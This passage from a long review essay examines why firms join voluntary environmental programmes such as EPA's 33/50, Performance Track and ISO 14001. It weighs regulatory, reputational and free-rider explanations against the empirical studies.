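where C is what the agreement would cost the firm, p is the chance of a law if it refuses, and L is what the law would cost it. The regulator makes a similar calculation and signs only if the agreed cut is at least as good for the public as the chance of a law.

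Suppose a law would make a firm cut its pollution by 10 tonnes a year, at a cost of $16,000. If the firm could choose its own methods, the cost would be $100 times the square of the number of tonnes cut, so cutting 10 tonnes would cost $10,000 and cutting 4 tonnes would cost $1,600.

| Chance of a law | Expected cost of refusing | Largest cut the firm would accept | Expected cut without an agreement |
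|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,600 | 4 tonnes | 1 tonne |
| 40% | $6,400 | 8 tonnes | 4 tonnes |
| 62.5% | $10,000 | 10 tonnes | 6.25 tonnes |

When the chance of a law is 40 per cent, the firm would rather agree to a cut of up to 8 tonnes than refuse. A regulator who wants only the largest expected cut would accept anything above 4 tonnes. Both therefore gain from a deal between 4 and 8 tonnes, and where they settle depends on who bargains harder.

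In a companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) find that a single firm and the regulator can always reach an agreement that benefits both. The agreed cut generally grows with the chance of a law. If that chance is high enough, the firm may agree to the cut that would be best for society. In the example, a firm facing a 62.5 per cent chance would accept the full 10-tonne cut if it had to, but a firm that negotiates well might have to cut only 7 tonnes.

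Segerson and Miceli treat the chance of a law as fixed. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) let the regulator raise it by working harder to persuade legislators. They find that a firm can gain by cutting some pollution unasked, before the talks begin, because the regulator then has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into getting one. Suppose the firm in the example first cuts 2 tonnes, at a cost of $400, and the chance of a law falls from 40 to 30 per cent. Refusing the agreement would then cost the firm $5,080 on average, and the largest cut it would accept would fall from 8 tonnes to about 7.1.

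### One firm among thousands

Most voluntary programmes invite many firms, so it is much less clear that one firm can affect the law by joining. Suppose a law would cost each firm $1 million, joining costs $20,000, and the chance of the law would fall by 50 percentage points if every firm joined. In an industry of ten firms, each one that joins lowers the chance by 5 points, which is worth $50,000 to it, so it joins. In an industry of 10,000 firms, each one lowers the chance by only 0.005 points, which is worth $50, so none of them joins, even though each would be $480,000 better off if they all did.

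This free-rider problem explains why Segerson and Miceli found that agreements are less likely when several firms face the same threat. But free-riding doesn't always stop an agreement. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms, each emitting 10 units of pollution and earning $100. The regulator wants to cut their total emissions from 20 units to 16. If the firms don't do this voluntarily, it will tax both of them $4 for every unit they still emit. The table shows what one firm earns, depending on what the other does.

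| | The other firm joins | The other firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Join | $96 | $84 |
| Stay out | $100 | $64 |

Each firm would prefer that the other make the whole cut. But if the other refuses, a firm earns $84 by making the whole cut alone and only $64 by paying the tax, so one firm joins and the other free-rides. Dawson and Segerson show a similar result in larger industries, where some firms meet the target and the rest benefit. The cut costs more than necessary because a few firms make all of it.

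The agreement survives in this example because the regulator has set an industry-wide target and promised to impose the tax if the firms miss it, so one firm's decision can determine whether they all pay. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* similarly finds that if firms outside an agreement benefit as much as those inside, no agreement forms unless the regulator sets an industry target, and that if members benefit somewhat more than outsiders, an agreement can form, but only with a rule requiring a minimum number of participants.

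Some European agreements came closer to these conditions than most American programmes did. Dawson and Segerson mention agreements that firms made in the German energy sector under the threat of a carbon tax, and in Norway under the threat of a packaging tax. They also cite a European Environment Agency survey that found a lot of free-riding by small and medium-sized firms when a trade association had signed on behalf of its industry.

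Performance Track had no industry target and no minimum membership. A plant that joined it to prevent a new law would have been making the $50 calculation.

### Keeping campaigners at home

A firm can also try to prevent a law without signing anything. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this in three stages. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then see these cuts and decide whether to organise and lobby for a stricter law, which the firms would lobby against. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods under the resulting rules.

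Firms are most likely to act voluntarily to prevent a law when lobbying for it is neither very cheap nor very expensive. Suppose a strict law would be worth $10 million to the public and lobbying for it would cost $3 million. If firms clean up enough to bring the remaining gain from a law below $3 million, lobbying is no longer worthwhile. If lobbying would cost more than $10 million, there is no threat of a law and firms need do nothing. If lobbying is almost free, firms would have to give the public nearly everything the law would, and they may prefer to risk the law passing.

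Free-riding is a problem here too. Maxwell and his colleagues find that firms can prevent a law in more circumstances if they coordinate, which is one reason to expect trade associations to matter.

They tested the idea on releases of seventeen toxic chemicals across American states from 1987 to 1992, when total releases fell by 40 per cent. They measured the threat of regulation by the share of each state's population that belonged to conservation groups, and allowed for the possibility that pollution itself drives people to join such groups. States with higher membership had lower releases, as the theory predicts.

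Conservation group members lobby, but they are also customers, neighbours and employees, so a firm may cut its pollution to please them even if it doesn't fear a new law. The period also began when the federal government started publishing figures on plants' toxic releases, which could embarrass a company directly as well as help campaigners. These data measure how much firms polluted, so they can't show whether fear of a new law would lead a firm to join a programme.

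### Who joined 33/50, and how regulators treated them

Innes and Sam directly examined why firms joined 33/50 by comparing what had happened beforehand to 165 manufacturers that joined and 160 that did not. EPA had invited all 325 in 1991.

| | Joined | Did not join |
|---|---|---|
| Had a Clean Air Act enforcement action in 1989–90 | 42% | 10% |
| Clean Air Act inspections in 1989–90 (average) | 13.5 | 2.6 |
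| Contaminated sites it might have to help pay for (average) | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| Employees (average) | 34,400 | 5,000 |

Members had clearly had more contact with the regulator than non-members, but they were also about seven times larger. After adjusting for the number of employees, toxic releases, industry and other differences, Innes and Sam estimated that a recent enforcement action made a company about 12 percentage points more likely to join, a large effect given that about half the sample joined. Companies with more inspections were also more likely to join. Enforcement actions after the first made no clear difference.

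These estimates may still partly reflect size. Inspections are totalled across all of a company's plants, and the estimates don't adjust for the number of plants. A company with fifty small plants will be inspected more often than one with two large plants, even if both have the same number of workers and regulators treat each plant alike. It may also be more likely to join for reasons unrelated to inspections, such as having a central environmental staff to write the letter.

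Innes and Sam then followed 1,257 plants through 1995 to see whether regulators treated members more leniently. The table shows the share of plants that had at least one inspection or enforcement action in an average year.

| | 1989–91 | 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' plants inspected | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| Other plants inspected | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| Members' plants facing enforcement action | 5.2% | 7.5% |
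| Other plants facing enforcement action | 6.1% | 10.6% |

Regulators took more enforcement action against both members and non-members after 33/50 began, but the increase was smaller for members. Inspections became slightly less common at members' plants and slightly more common at non-members' plants. After adjusting for factors including pollution, past violations and location, Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995 membership had cut a plant's chance of an inspection by 26 per cent and its chance of an enforcement action by 44 per cent. Using a model of the number of inspections, they estimated that membership reduced inspections by 37 per cent.

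Before the adjustments, the average number of inspections per plant had risen by the same tiny amount in both groups. Innes and Sam think this is because regulators were turning their attention to larger firms in those years, so members' inspections would have risen faster if they had not joined. That is plausible, but it means the estimated fall in inspections depends on the model correctly predicting how many inspections members would have had without joining.

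Even if regulators did go easier on members, this doesn't prove that firms joined for that reason. 33/50 was EPA's first formal programme of its kind, so managers in 1991 couldn't look at how earlier members had been treated, and the agency was telling them in writing that joining would bring no relief. Some may well have guessed that EPA would be lenient anyway, since it is natural to expect officials to be kinder to a company that has just done what they asked. But a company that had recently broken the law could also have joined to repair its reputation.

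Public recognition, however, seems to have been a weak reason to join 33/50. EPA promised it, but Innes and Sam found little evidence that the wider public knew which companies had joined, and it took a researcher some effort to get the list. Companies could still impress EPA by joining, since it knew which ones had written to it.

They also tested whether fear of new laws led companies to join, using Sierra Club membership in the states where each company had plants as the measure. Members and non-members of the programme differed little on this measure at first, but after adjustments, companies in states with more Sierra Club members were more likely to join. The article reports that a 1 per cent rise in Sierra Club membership raised the participation rate by 1.4 to 2.4 per cent, but its published coefficients imply only about 0.14 to 0.24 percentage points, so the reported figures probably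 have a misplaced decimal point. On the smaller figures, 10 per cent more Sierra Club members would make a company only about 1 or 2 points more likely to join. This effect could reflect pressure from neighbours as much as fear of new laws.

Companies in industries that campaigners were boycotting also seemed more likely to join. This result is weak because it was statistically significant only in the most elaborate version of the model, and only at the 10 per cent level. None of the companies in the sample faced a boycott themselves.

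### Confessing after an inspection

Firms also respond to recent enforcement when deciding whether to report themselves. In *Coerced Confessions*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) studied EPA's Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. They found that plants were more likely to disclose a violation if they had recently experienced enforcement measures, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

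This suggests that rewards and threats can reinforce each other. A plant that doesn't expect to be caught gains little from an offer of a lower penalty, so more inspections make the same offer more attractive. If that holds for voluntary programmes generally, researchers who compare programmes only by their rewards will miss part of what attracts firms.

Disclosing a violation isn't quite the same as joining a programme, though. A plant can disclose a violation only after breaking a rule, and a recent inspection may simply have led its managers to look harder and find one. Applicants to Performance Track needed a clean record, so a plant with a violation might have been more likely to use the Audit Policy than to apply.

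### Metal finishers and a rule that never came

The Strategic Goals Program is a better test of whether firms join because they fear new rules, since its members knew which rule they might face. It was for metal finishers, which plate, polish and coat metal parts and are usually small firms with a single site. In 1995, EPA proposed strict new limits on the waste water from making metal products and machinery. While that proposal was pending, EPA and several trade associations worked out the voluntary programme, which they launched at the end of 1997. Members promised to meet seven goals by 2002, including a 50 per cent cut in water use and a 90 per cent cut in releases of toxic organic chemicals. They got free environmental audits, training and technical help.

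Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, studied 199 of these plants, 65 of them members. They measured each plant's exposure to the proposed rule as the share of its toxic air emissions that came from chemicals the rule would cover. In the full sample, plants with all their emissions covered were 11 to 14 percentage points more likely to join than plants with none, but this could easily have been due to chance. In a smaller sample of 166 plants with better data, the difference was 17 to 20 points and probably wasn't due to chance.

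So exposure to the proposed rule may have encouraged plants to join, but the evidence is not strong. The measure of exposure is also indirect, because the rule was about waste water and the data are about air pollution. Brouhle and his colleagues argue, reasonably, that the same processes cause both kinds of pollution, but a rough measure tends to make a real effect look smaller than it is.

The analysis also left out plants that joined in 2000 or 2001, because they had little time to change their emissions before the programme ended. This makes more sense for studying pollution than for studying motives. Most of the programme's new members joined in 2000 or later, and EPA proposed a stricter version of the rule in 2001, so the excluded plants may include some of those most worried about the rule.

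After adjustments, neither past penalties nor past violations significantly predicted joining. Members' penalties over the previous five years averaged $946, against $2,577 for other plants, and the two groups had almost exactly the same number of violations. This disagrees with the findings on 33/50. Brouhle and his colleagues suggest that metal finishers may not have expected membership to affect how closely EPA watched them. Another possibility is that large companies, which deal with EPA at dozens of plants, have more use for its goodwill than a shop with 90 employees.

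The strongest predictor of joining was belonging to the National Association of Metal Finishers, one of the trade associations that had helped to launch the programme. About 80 per cent of participating plants belonged to it, compared with 35 per cent of other plants, and after adjustments, belonging raised the chance of joining the programme by 33 to 38 percentage points. The association advertised the programme and urged its members to join, so publicity may explain part of the effect. But a trade association can also overcome free-riding, because it represents the whole industry, which would gain if EPA dropped the rule, and can put social pressure on shops that refuse to help.

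In February 2003, EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule. Its stated reason was that the rule would have closed half of the independent shops, not that the voluntary programme had made the rule unnecessary. By then, roughly 550 plants had joined the programme, in an industry with about 3,400 establishments. Shops that had not joined received the same exemption.

Both members and non-members seem to have cut pollution in response to the threatened rule. Membership made no statistically significant difference over the whole period. Between 1995 and 2003, average air emissions fell by 49 per cent across the sample but by only 7 per cent among members, although a few heavily polluting non-members account for much of that gap.

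Brouhle and his colleagues found that plants that reduced the share of their emissions covered by the rule also cut their total emissions more. They take this as evidence that the threat worked, but some of the link may be arithmetic. If a plant emits 50 pounds of covered chemicals and 50 of others, and cuts the covered ones to 10, its total falls by 40 per cent and its covered share falls from 50 to 17 per cent. Both numbers would fall by the same amount whether the plant made the cut because of the threat or to save money on solvents.

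Members cut emissions less than similar plants did in the early years of the programme, but more between 1999–2000 and 2002–03, when EPA was proposing the stricter rule. They may have wanted to show that the voluntary programme was working before EPA made its final decision. Or they may just have needed a few years to make use of the technical help.

### What the surveys can and cannot rule out

The Performance Track surveys found little interest in the regulatory benefits that EPA advertised, but that doesn't refute these accounts. EPA denied that 33/50 members would get any leniency, so a survey could not have listed leniency among that programme's benefits for managers to rate. A manager who hoped for it anyway might have said he wanted a good relationship with the agency. Fear of a new law would not appear on such a list either, because a firm that prevents a law gets nothing it didn't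 have before. When Delmas and Toffel asked about legislation, most electric utilities said they wanted to influence it.

Comparisons between members and non-members can also miss the effect of a threat that every firm faces. Every metal finisher had some reason to worry about the proposed rule. According to Brouhle and his colleagues, an evaluation of the initiative behind the Strategic Goals Program listed the rule as one reason the parties were able to agree on the programme's terms. If so, the threat helped to create the programme, and a study of who joined would capture only part of the threat's influence.

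In a survey, plants that applied to Performance Track thought strict regulation no more likely than other plants did (3.5 against 3.6), which is evidence against fear of new rules as a reason for applying. It is much weaker evidence against the bargaining model, because that model assumes a firm's own decision affects the chance of a law, and one plant's decision to join Performance Track would hardly have affected it.

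Performance Track applicants cared no more than other plants about getting help if a compliance problem arose. This is stronger evidence against regulatory motives because free-riding can't explain it: a plant gets leniency for itself however many others join. But Performance Track required a clean record, which kept out many of the plants with the most to fear from enforcement, whereas companies in trouble with their inspectors could still join 33/50.

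## How well does reputation explain who joins?

A company that had recently broken the law may have joined 33/50 to repair its reputation with customers, investors, neighbours, employees or regulators. These groups know different things about a company and can do different things for it. If firms join voluntary programmes to win the good opinion of one group, the members should be the firms that need that group's good opinion most.

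| Audience | What its good opinion can bring | Who should be likelier to join |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | More sales or higher prices | Firms that sell to the public or to demanding buyers |
| Investors | A higher share price, less trouble from activist shareholders | Listed companies, above all those under pressure from shareholders |
| Neighbours and campaigners | Less opposition and bad publicity | Conspicuous polluters, and plants near many homes |
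| Employees | Better morale and easier hiring | Firms with many staff |
| Regulators | Trust, and the benefit of the doubt after a mistake | Heavily regulated firms, above all those with poor records |

Most studies find that large companies join more often, but this does not help distinguish between the audiences, because a large company fits every row of the table.

Economists have worked out the reputational explanation in most detail for customers. Videras and Alberini (2000), in *The Appeal of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, describe a model by Seema Arora and Shubhashis Gangopadhyay in which shoppers differ in how much extra they will pay for a cleaner product. One firm goes beyond the law to win the wealthier shoppers, and its rival doesn't. The model explains why only some firms in an industry would do more than the law requires, but not why they would join a programme to do it.

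### A name that outsiders cannot use

A firm can pollute less without joining a programme, and if using less solvent saves money, it saves the same amount either way. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, argue that firms join because members share a brand name that other firms may not use. They treat a voluntary programme as a club, an idea they take from the economist James Buchanan. One member can enjoy a club's benefits without leaving less for the others, and the club can exclude outsiders from those benefits.

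The programme's name is valuable because outsiders can't see most of what a plant does about its pollution. Buyers and neighbours can't easily check a plant's claim that it manages pollution well, but if they trust the programme's standards, they can look for the certificate instead.

Suppose an environmental management system would cost a plant $60,000 and save it $40,000. The plant would lose $20,000 by installing it, and announcing it would bring in nothing if nobody believed the announcement. The programme's audit and certificate cost another $15,000, but they make the claim believable, which earns the plant goodwill worth $50,000. Joining therefore leaves the plant $15,000 better off than doing nothing, and without that option it would not install the system.

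Each new member makes the programme's name a little better known and spreads the cost of building it up across more firms. But Potoski and Prakash accept that a programme can have too many members. If every firm joined, the name would no longer set any of them apart.

Club theory explains why a firm would join a programme rather than act alone, but the reputational benefit depends on outsiders valuing the programme's name. Potoski and Prakash interviewed managers at three plants with ISO 14001 certificates, and only one described the certificate as a signal to consumers. Another thought suppliers had noticed it but doubted that most consumers would recognise it. The third was disappointed that her parent company used it so little in its marketing. One plant got a favourable article in the local newspaper, but an earlier award for preventing pollution had received more prominent coverage.

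The researchers also spoke to nine state and federal environmental regulators, all of whom recognised ISO 14001 as a sign of some commitment. A Wisconsin official called it the "gold standard" among environmental management systems, but added that very few regulators would approve certified plants automatically. Reputation is harder to separate from regulation when the people who most clearly knew the brand were regulators.

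### Companies that sell to the public

The best-known evidence for the customer version comes from 33/50. Arora and Cason (1996), in *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?*, found that participation was higher in industries that spent more on advertising, which they used as a stand-in for contact with consumers. Their sample had more than 7,000 firms, about 1,100 of which had joined. They had explained their approach in a 1994 article in the magazine Resources, *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*.

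Shoppers could reward members only if they knew which companies had joined, and Innes and Sam found little sign that they did. But a company that advertises heavily may care more about avoiding blame than about winning praise. Soon after the first Toxics Release Inventory came out, citizens' groups paid for a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* that named the ten largest corporate polluters of land, water and air. According to Arora and Cason, companies that featured prominently went straight to EPA and promised to improve. Monsanto had acted before the advertisement appeared. When it learned that it was among the largest polluters, it pledged to cut its toxic air releases by 90 per cent by the end of 1992, although it was breaking no environmental standard.

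A similar episode led to 33/50. In the 1980s EPA ranked industrial plants by the health risk from their air pollution and published the results at a congressman's request. According to Coglianese and Nash, the companies that stood out were mostly obeying the law, and EPA had no authority to regulate them further. Even so, in 1989 the head of EPA persuaded the nine companies at the top of the list to promise an 83 per cent cut in their toxic air emissions by 1993. Fear of enforcement can't easily explain that promise, but fear of a new law might, since a member of Congress had asked for the list.

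These companies made their promises just after the public learned how much they polluted, and that timing is better evidence of a reputational motive than a correlation with advertising. But they were responding to bad publicity, which most firms that might join a programme never get.

Arora and Cason thought that 33/50 members were not seeking leniency, because when EPA fined 23 companies under the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1993, the eight members received the highest fines. This evidence is thin, since members tended to be large polluters, which might have faced still higher fines outside the programme. Innes and Sam later looked at a much larger set of plants and found that members were treated more leniently. Arora and Cason also allowed that members might have expected favours that EPA didn't give them.

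### Three programmes, one set of companies

Julio Videras and Anna Alberini came closer to separating the audiences by following the same 218 manufacturers through three EPA programmes. All were in the Standard & Poor's 500, an index of large American companies. Members of Green Lights promised to install efficient lighting, and members of WasteWise promised to cut ordinary waste such as office paper and packaging.

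| | 33/50 | Green Lights | WasteWise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulation of the pollution | Strict | Weak | Weak |
| Share of the companies that joined | 56% | 31% | 34% |
| Were makers of consumer goods likelier to join? | No | Yes, before full adjustment | Yes |
| Were companies that published environmental reports likelier to join? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Were companies with poor records likelier to join? | Yes | Slightly | Mixed |

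Making consumer goods raised a company's chance of joining WasteWise by about 17 percentage points but made no clear difference to joining 33/50, the programme that had provided most of the evidence for the customer explanation. Videras and Alberini point out that an earlier study of chemical firms by Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon did find an effect on 33/50 membership, but for 1991–93, whereas their own data cover 1993–95. Publicity may have mattered less once the programme was well established. It is also possible that every company in the S&P 500 is so conspicuous that selling to shoppers adds little.

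Videras and Alberini's evidence that companies join for publicity comes mostly from environmental reports, which companies write for investors and the public. Companies that published one were 23 percentage points more likely to join WasteWise and 29 points more likely to join Green Lights. But this explanation is close to circular, as it is with organisational extroversion, because publishing a report and joining a programme are similar acts and neither explains the other. The researchers saw the problem and looked for another trait that would predict reporting, but found nothing good enough to use.

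Companies that had to clean up their own hazardous waste, or that might have to help pay for contaminated sites, were more likely to join 33/50. Videras and Alberini conclude that a bad record draws companies only into programmes that deal with heavily regulated pollution. However, their table also shows a link between contaminated sites and joining Green Lights, about a seventh as large as the link for 33/50. Companies with more contaminated sites were less likely to join WasteWise, while those with larger hazardous waste fines were perhaps slightly more likely to join.

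These companies chose the programme about the chemicals that regulators cared most about, which suggests that they wanted to impress regulators rather than the public. They could have looked greener by joining WasteWise or Green Lights, and efficient lighting even pays for itself. Public reputation can't be ruled out as a motive, though, because a company notorious for toxic waste would look unconvincing if it promoted its efficient lighting.

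Two smaller results also suggest that not every company joined for publicity. Companies that linked managers' pay to environmental performance were more likely to join 33/50 but less likely to join WasteWise. EPA officials told the researchers that the agency didn't regard membership in itself as a sign of good performance, so managers with bonuses at stake might well have skipped WasteWise, a programme about office paper. Companies that spent less on research were more likely to join 33/50, possibly because they hoped to learn techniques from EPA and other members.

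### Certificates that customers demand

ISO 14001 offered no regulatory relief, yet it had about ten times as many American members as Performance Track, which did, so reputation seems to attract more firms than regulatory rewards do. Joining was also expensive. Potoski and Prakash cite estimates of $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility for setting up the system and having it audited, and an EPA official told them that large facilities spent about $1 million.

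Different entry rules complicate the comparison between ISO 14001 and Performance Track, because a plant with a poor compliance record could get an ISO 14001 certificate but couldn't join Performance Track. Performance Track's regulatory relief was also worth so little that the comparison is mostly between two kinds of recognition. Most certified plants stayed out of Performance Track even though they already had the management system it required, so firms evidently want recognition from particular people rather than recognition in general.

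For many certified plants, the people whose opinion matters are probably business customers. Potoski and Prakash note that Ford required its suppliers to be certified, and they count this as evidence of the value of the certification's brand. But a supplier that gets certified to keep Ford's business is meeting a condition of sale, and need not care whether Ford thinks well of it. The same is true of a haulier that joined the customs security programme C-TPAT because its clients insisted.

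A certificate that improves a supplier's reputation by setting it apart loses value as rivals get one. If buyers require the certificate, a supplier without one loses the contract even when every rival has one. Potoski and Prakash found that virtually all the major carmakers in the United States were moving towards certifying all their facilities to ISO 14001, and Honda advertised that its major plants around the world already met the standard. A certificate that every carmaker holds can't distinguish any of them, so among carmakers and their suppliers ISO 14001 already looked more like a condition of sale than a way to stand out.

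Reputation may still matter further up the supply chain. Ford might demand certificates because it wants car buyers to think well of it, or because it wants fewer disruptions at its suppliers' plants. Either way, the supplier's own reason for joining is commercial. This commercial motive may also explain much of Delmas and Toffel's finding that plants under more pressure from customers, suppliers and competitors were more likely to adopt ISO 14001.

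### Investors were not impressed

Companies often claim that investors reward good environmental behaviour. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn (2011), in *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth*, tested this by looking at share prices when companies announced they had joined Climate Leaders, a programme the EPA started in 2002. Members measured their greenhouse gas emissions and then set a goal for cutting them over five to ten years.

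For each day around an announcement, the researchers calculated an abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

where α and β describe how the company's shares had moved with the market over roughly the previous year. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2, so that the shares usually rise 1.2 per cent when the market rises 1 per cent. If the market rises 1 per cent and the shares rise only 0.2 per cent, the abnormal return is −1 per cent. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn added up these returns over three days, after dropping 78 announcements that coincided with other important company news.

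Companies' shares fell by an average of 1.0 per cent when they joined and by another 1.1 per cent when they announced a specific goal. Excluding the turmoil of autumn 2008, 39 of 58 joining companies had negative abnormal returns. The average loss was $3 billion, but a few very large companies probably account for much of it, since $3 billion is over 3 per cent of the average member's market value.

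These falls show that investors expected the cost of cutting emissions to exceed all the benefits of membership combined, including any goodwill from customers and staff. Membership could still have helped a company's reputation. The researchers also studied companies that endorsed the Ceres Principles, a ten-point environmental code with no specific targets, and found no clear change in their share prices. An earlier study that they describe found that share prices rose when companies won environmental awards. An award usually honours work the company has already paid for, whereas a member of Climate Leaders was promising to spend.

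One result suggests that goodwill had some value. In five of the six versions of the researchers' analysis, the share price fell less when newspapers were writing more about climate change. Membership may have helped firms more with customers and the public when people were paying attention, though never enough to make up for the expected cost.

If joining cost shareholders money, somebody must have wanted it for other reasons. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn compared 78 members with 1,237 companies in the same industries and found that members had faced more shareholder resolutions on climate change. Among companies for which they had the data, members also gave shareholders fewer rights, which leaves managers freer to follow their own preferences. A few determined shareholders may therefore push a company into a programme that investors as a whole dislike. But the companies in the study had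 faced only 0.12 such resolutions on average, so at least seven in eight had faced none. Members that had faced none may have joined because their managers liked the idea, and those managers may have valued the praise more than their shareholders did.

The researchers also checked the share prices of members' rivals, which didn't move noticeably when a company joined. If joining had made a climate law less likely, the rivals would have gained too. The lack of movement fits the earlier argument that one firm among thousands can do little to prevent a law by joining.

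### Neighbours and campaigners

Some evidence suggests that neighbours matter. Coglianese and Nash report that Performance Track members tended to be in fairly densely populated areas with better-educated residents and little poverty. Among transport equipment makers, plants surrounded by poorer households were less likely to join 33/50. Wealthier and better-educated residents may be quicker to complain and harder to ignore, or companies with newer and better-run plants may have built them in more prosperous towns. The matched study of ten plants couldn't show which explanation is right, because the plants in each pair had similar neighbours.

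Campaigners can discourage joining. In *Strategic environmental disclosure*, Kim and Lyon (2011) studied electric utilities that reported greenhouse gas cuts to a voluntary US Department of Energy registry. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, and non-participants' emissions fell. According to Grist's *Some disturbing findings on the U.S. DOE’s voluntary climate registry program*, which covered an early version of the research, 323 of the 550 reports came from companies whose emissions had increased.

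Thomas Lyon warned that the registry could become a tool for "companies worried about their image" (University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash*). But utilities under heavier pressure from environmental groups were less likely to take part. Kim and Lyon think this is because the groups saw the registry as greenwash, or misleading environmental publicity. Utilities under heavier regulatory pressure were more likely to join. If utilities joined to improve their image, they were more likely trying to impress government than environmentalists.

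The national environmental groups also disliked 33/50. Coglianese and Nash say the groups tended to see it as "a public relations ploy" and wanted companies to document their efforts before EPA praised them. Yet Innes and Sam found that companies were more likely to join if they were in states with more Sierra Club members, and perhaps if they were in boycotted industries. Joining wouldn't have won the groups' endorsement, so that can't have been what companies wanted. They may have wanted something to show to less expert critics, such as local residents and reporters, or to the politicians campaigners were lobbying.

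The evidence that employees influence the decision to join is the thinnest. Arora and Cason suggest that large companies joined 33/50 partly because a better environmental record wins goodwill from staff, but their only evidence is that companies with more employees were more likely to join. Such companies also have more customers, shareholders and inspectors, so this doesn't show that employees were the reason.

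### One company's accident, everybody's problem

In the explanations so far, each firm joins to improve its own standing. But in some industries the public hardly distinguishes one firm from another, so a disaster at one damages the reputation of the rest. In 1984 poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Arora and Cason put the toll at more than 2,500 dead and some 50,000 permanently disabled. Other chemical companies had nothing to do with the leak, but the public thought worse of them too.

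In 1991, Jean Bélanger, president of the Canadian chemical producers' association, said that if a paint or plating company mishandled chemicals, the headlines would blame chemicals and "we will all be tarred by the same brush" (from *Voluntary Codes*, a collection edited by Kernaghan Webb). A plating company might never have belonged to his association. An association can stop outsiders from using its logo, but they can still damage its members' reputation or benefit if the industry's reputation improves.

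Responsible Care is the American chemical industry's set of codes on health, safety and the environment. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, writes that the industry's trade association began it in 1989 in response to the public's poor view of the industry. Companies could enjoy many of the benefits of the association's lobbying without belonging to it, so the association risked losing members by making membership more demanding. Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government see as untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking in self-control. This is strong evidence that a bad collective reputation leads industries to create programmes.

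In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King tested directly whether an accident at one American chemical company harmed others. They found that this harm grew after the Bhopal disaster and shrank after the companies set up a shared system of rules for themselves. The companies therefore had good reason to worry about each other's accidents, and acting together seems to have helped, though some of the improvement may also reflect fading memories of Bhopal.

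A good name for the whole industry, like a successful campaign against a new law, benefits each company whatever it does itself, so it doesn't explain why any one company would do the work. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that opportunism could overcome the pressure to conform even in as powerful a scheme as Responsible Care. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, that they had sampled 1,500 chemical companies and allowed for differences in plant size and products. According to the newspaper's article, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), members had reduced their pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. At that time membership cost little and nobody enforced the promises members made.

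The results make sense if most members wanted the industry to look better but preferred that others pay for it. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still advertises figures for its members as a group, such as a 14 per cent fall in greenhouse gas intensity since 2017, so any member that did nothing gets the same credit as the rest.

Responsible Care is also weak evidence about individual choice, because members of the association had to take part. A company that wanted to stay in the association for its lobbying had to accept the codes as well. Arora and Cason thought this requirement might partly explain why so many chemical companies joined 33/50, a public programme with similar goals. If so, some of those companies joined 33/50 largely because of commitments they had already made to one another.

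### When the regulator is the audience

Potoski and Prakash list consumers, shareholders, neighbours and environmental groups as audiences that might reward a programme's members. They leave out regulators, although their clearest evidence that people recognised the ISO 14001 name came from regulators. If regulators count as an audience too, reputation can explain almost any firm's decision to join, so it can't tell us much about which firms will. A firm with a clean record joins to keep EPA's good opinion, a firm with a bad record joins to win it back, and a firm that joins in the hope of fewer inspections is also hoping that EPA will think well of it.

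A useful way to distinguish firms' motives is to ask who would have to know about the membership for it to be worth having. A firm that joins for its reputation would lose interest if nobody outside the regulator found out. A firm that wants a more trusting relationship with the regulator, or hopes for leniency, would join anyway.

The 33/50 programme came fairly close to testing whether reputation explains who joins. EPA printed members' names in its progress reports, but few people seem to have read them, and companies joined anyway. Many members were in trouble over hazardous waste or air pollution, while large manufacturers of consumer goods were no more likely to join than other companies. Many of these members probably wanted something from EPA that "reputation" doesn't describe well. The same may be true of Performance Track applicants, who rated government recognition as more important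 than other plants did but reported no more influence from customers.

A reputational motive in the ordinary sense is most convincing for companies that newspapers have just named as polluters. There is also some evidence of it among consumer-goods companies in an undemanding programme like WasteWise. The evidence on investors as a whole counts against it, and suppliers have little choice about joining when their business customers insist on a certificate. An agency could learn more by letting members keep their names off the public list and counting how many do.

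## Do firms that join go on to perform better?

A company that wanted only a certificate could send EPA its 33/50 letter and then change nothing, because EPA did not check. Members' behaviour after joining is therefore evidence of why they joined. A firm that joins for recognition alone has reason to make only the changes its audience can see. A firm that wants a regulator's trust usually has to do more, because the regulator can usually see more. A firm that joins to head off a new law needs the programme as a whole to succeed, but would prefer that other members do the work.

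Conduct is still an imperfect guide to motive. A sincere manager may lose the budget for a promised improvement, and a plant that was already very clean may have little left to improve. Researchers also have to work out how much of members' conduct results from membership.

### Separating the programme from its members

Members often differ from other firms before they join (a selection effect). Suppose a programme starts in 2000 and the average plant releases these amounts of a toxic chemical, in tonnes.

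| | 1997 | 2000 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that join in 2000 | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| Plants that never join | 110 | 100 | 90 |

The programme may have had no effect on releases. Members' releases fell by 20 tonnes after 2000. Subtracting the 10-tonne fall at the other plants gives a better estimate of the programme's effect than simply counting the whole fall, and leaves 10 tonnes. But members' releases had also fallen by 10 tonnes more than other plants' in the three years before the launch, so the remaining difference may have arisen without the programme.

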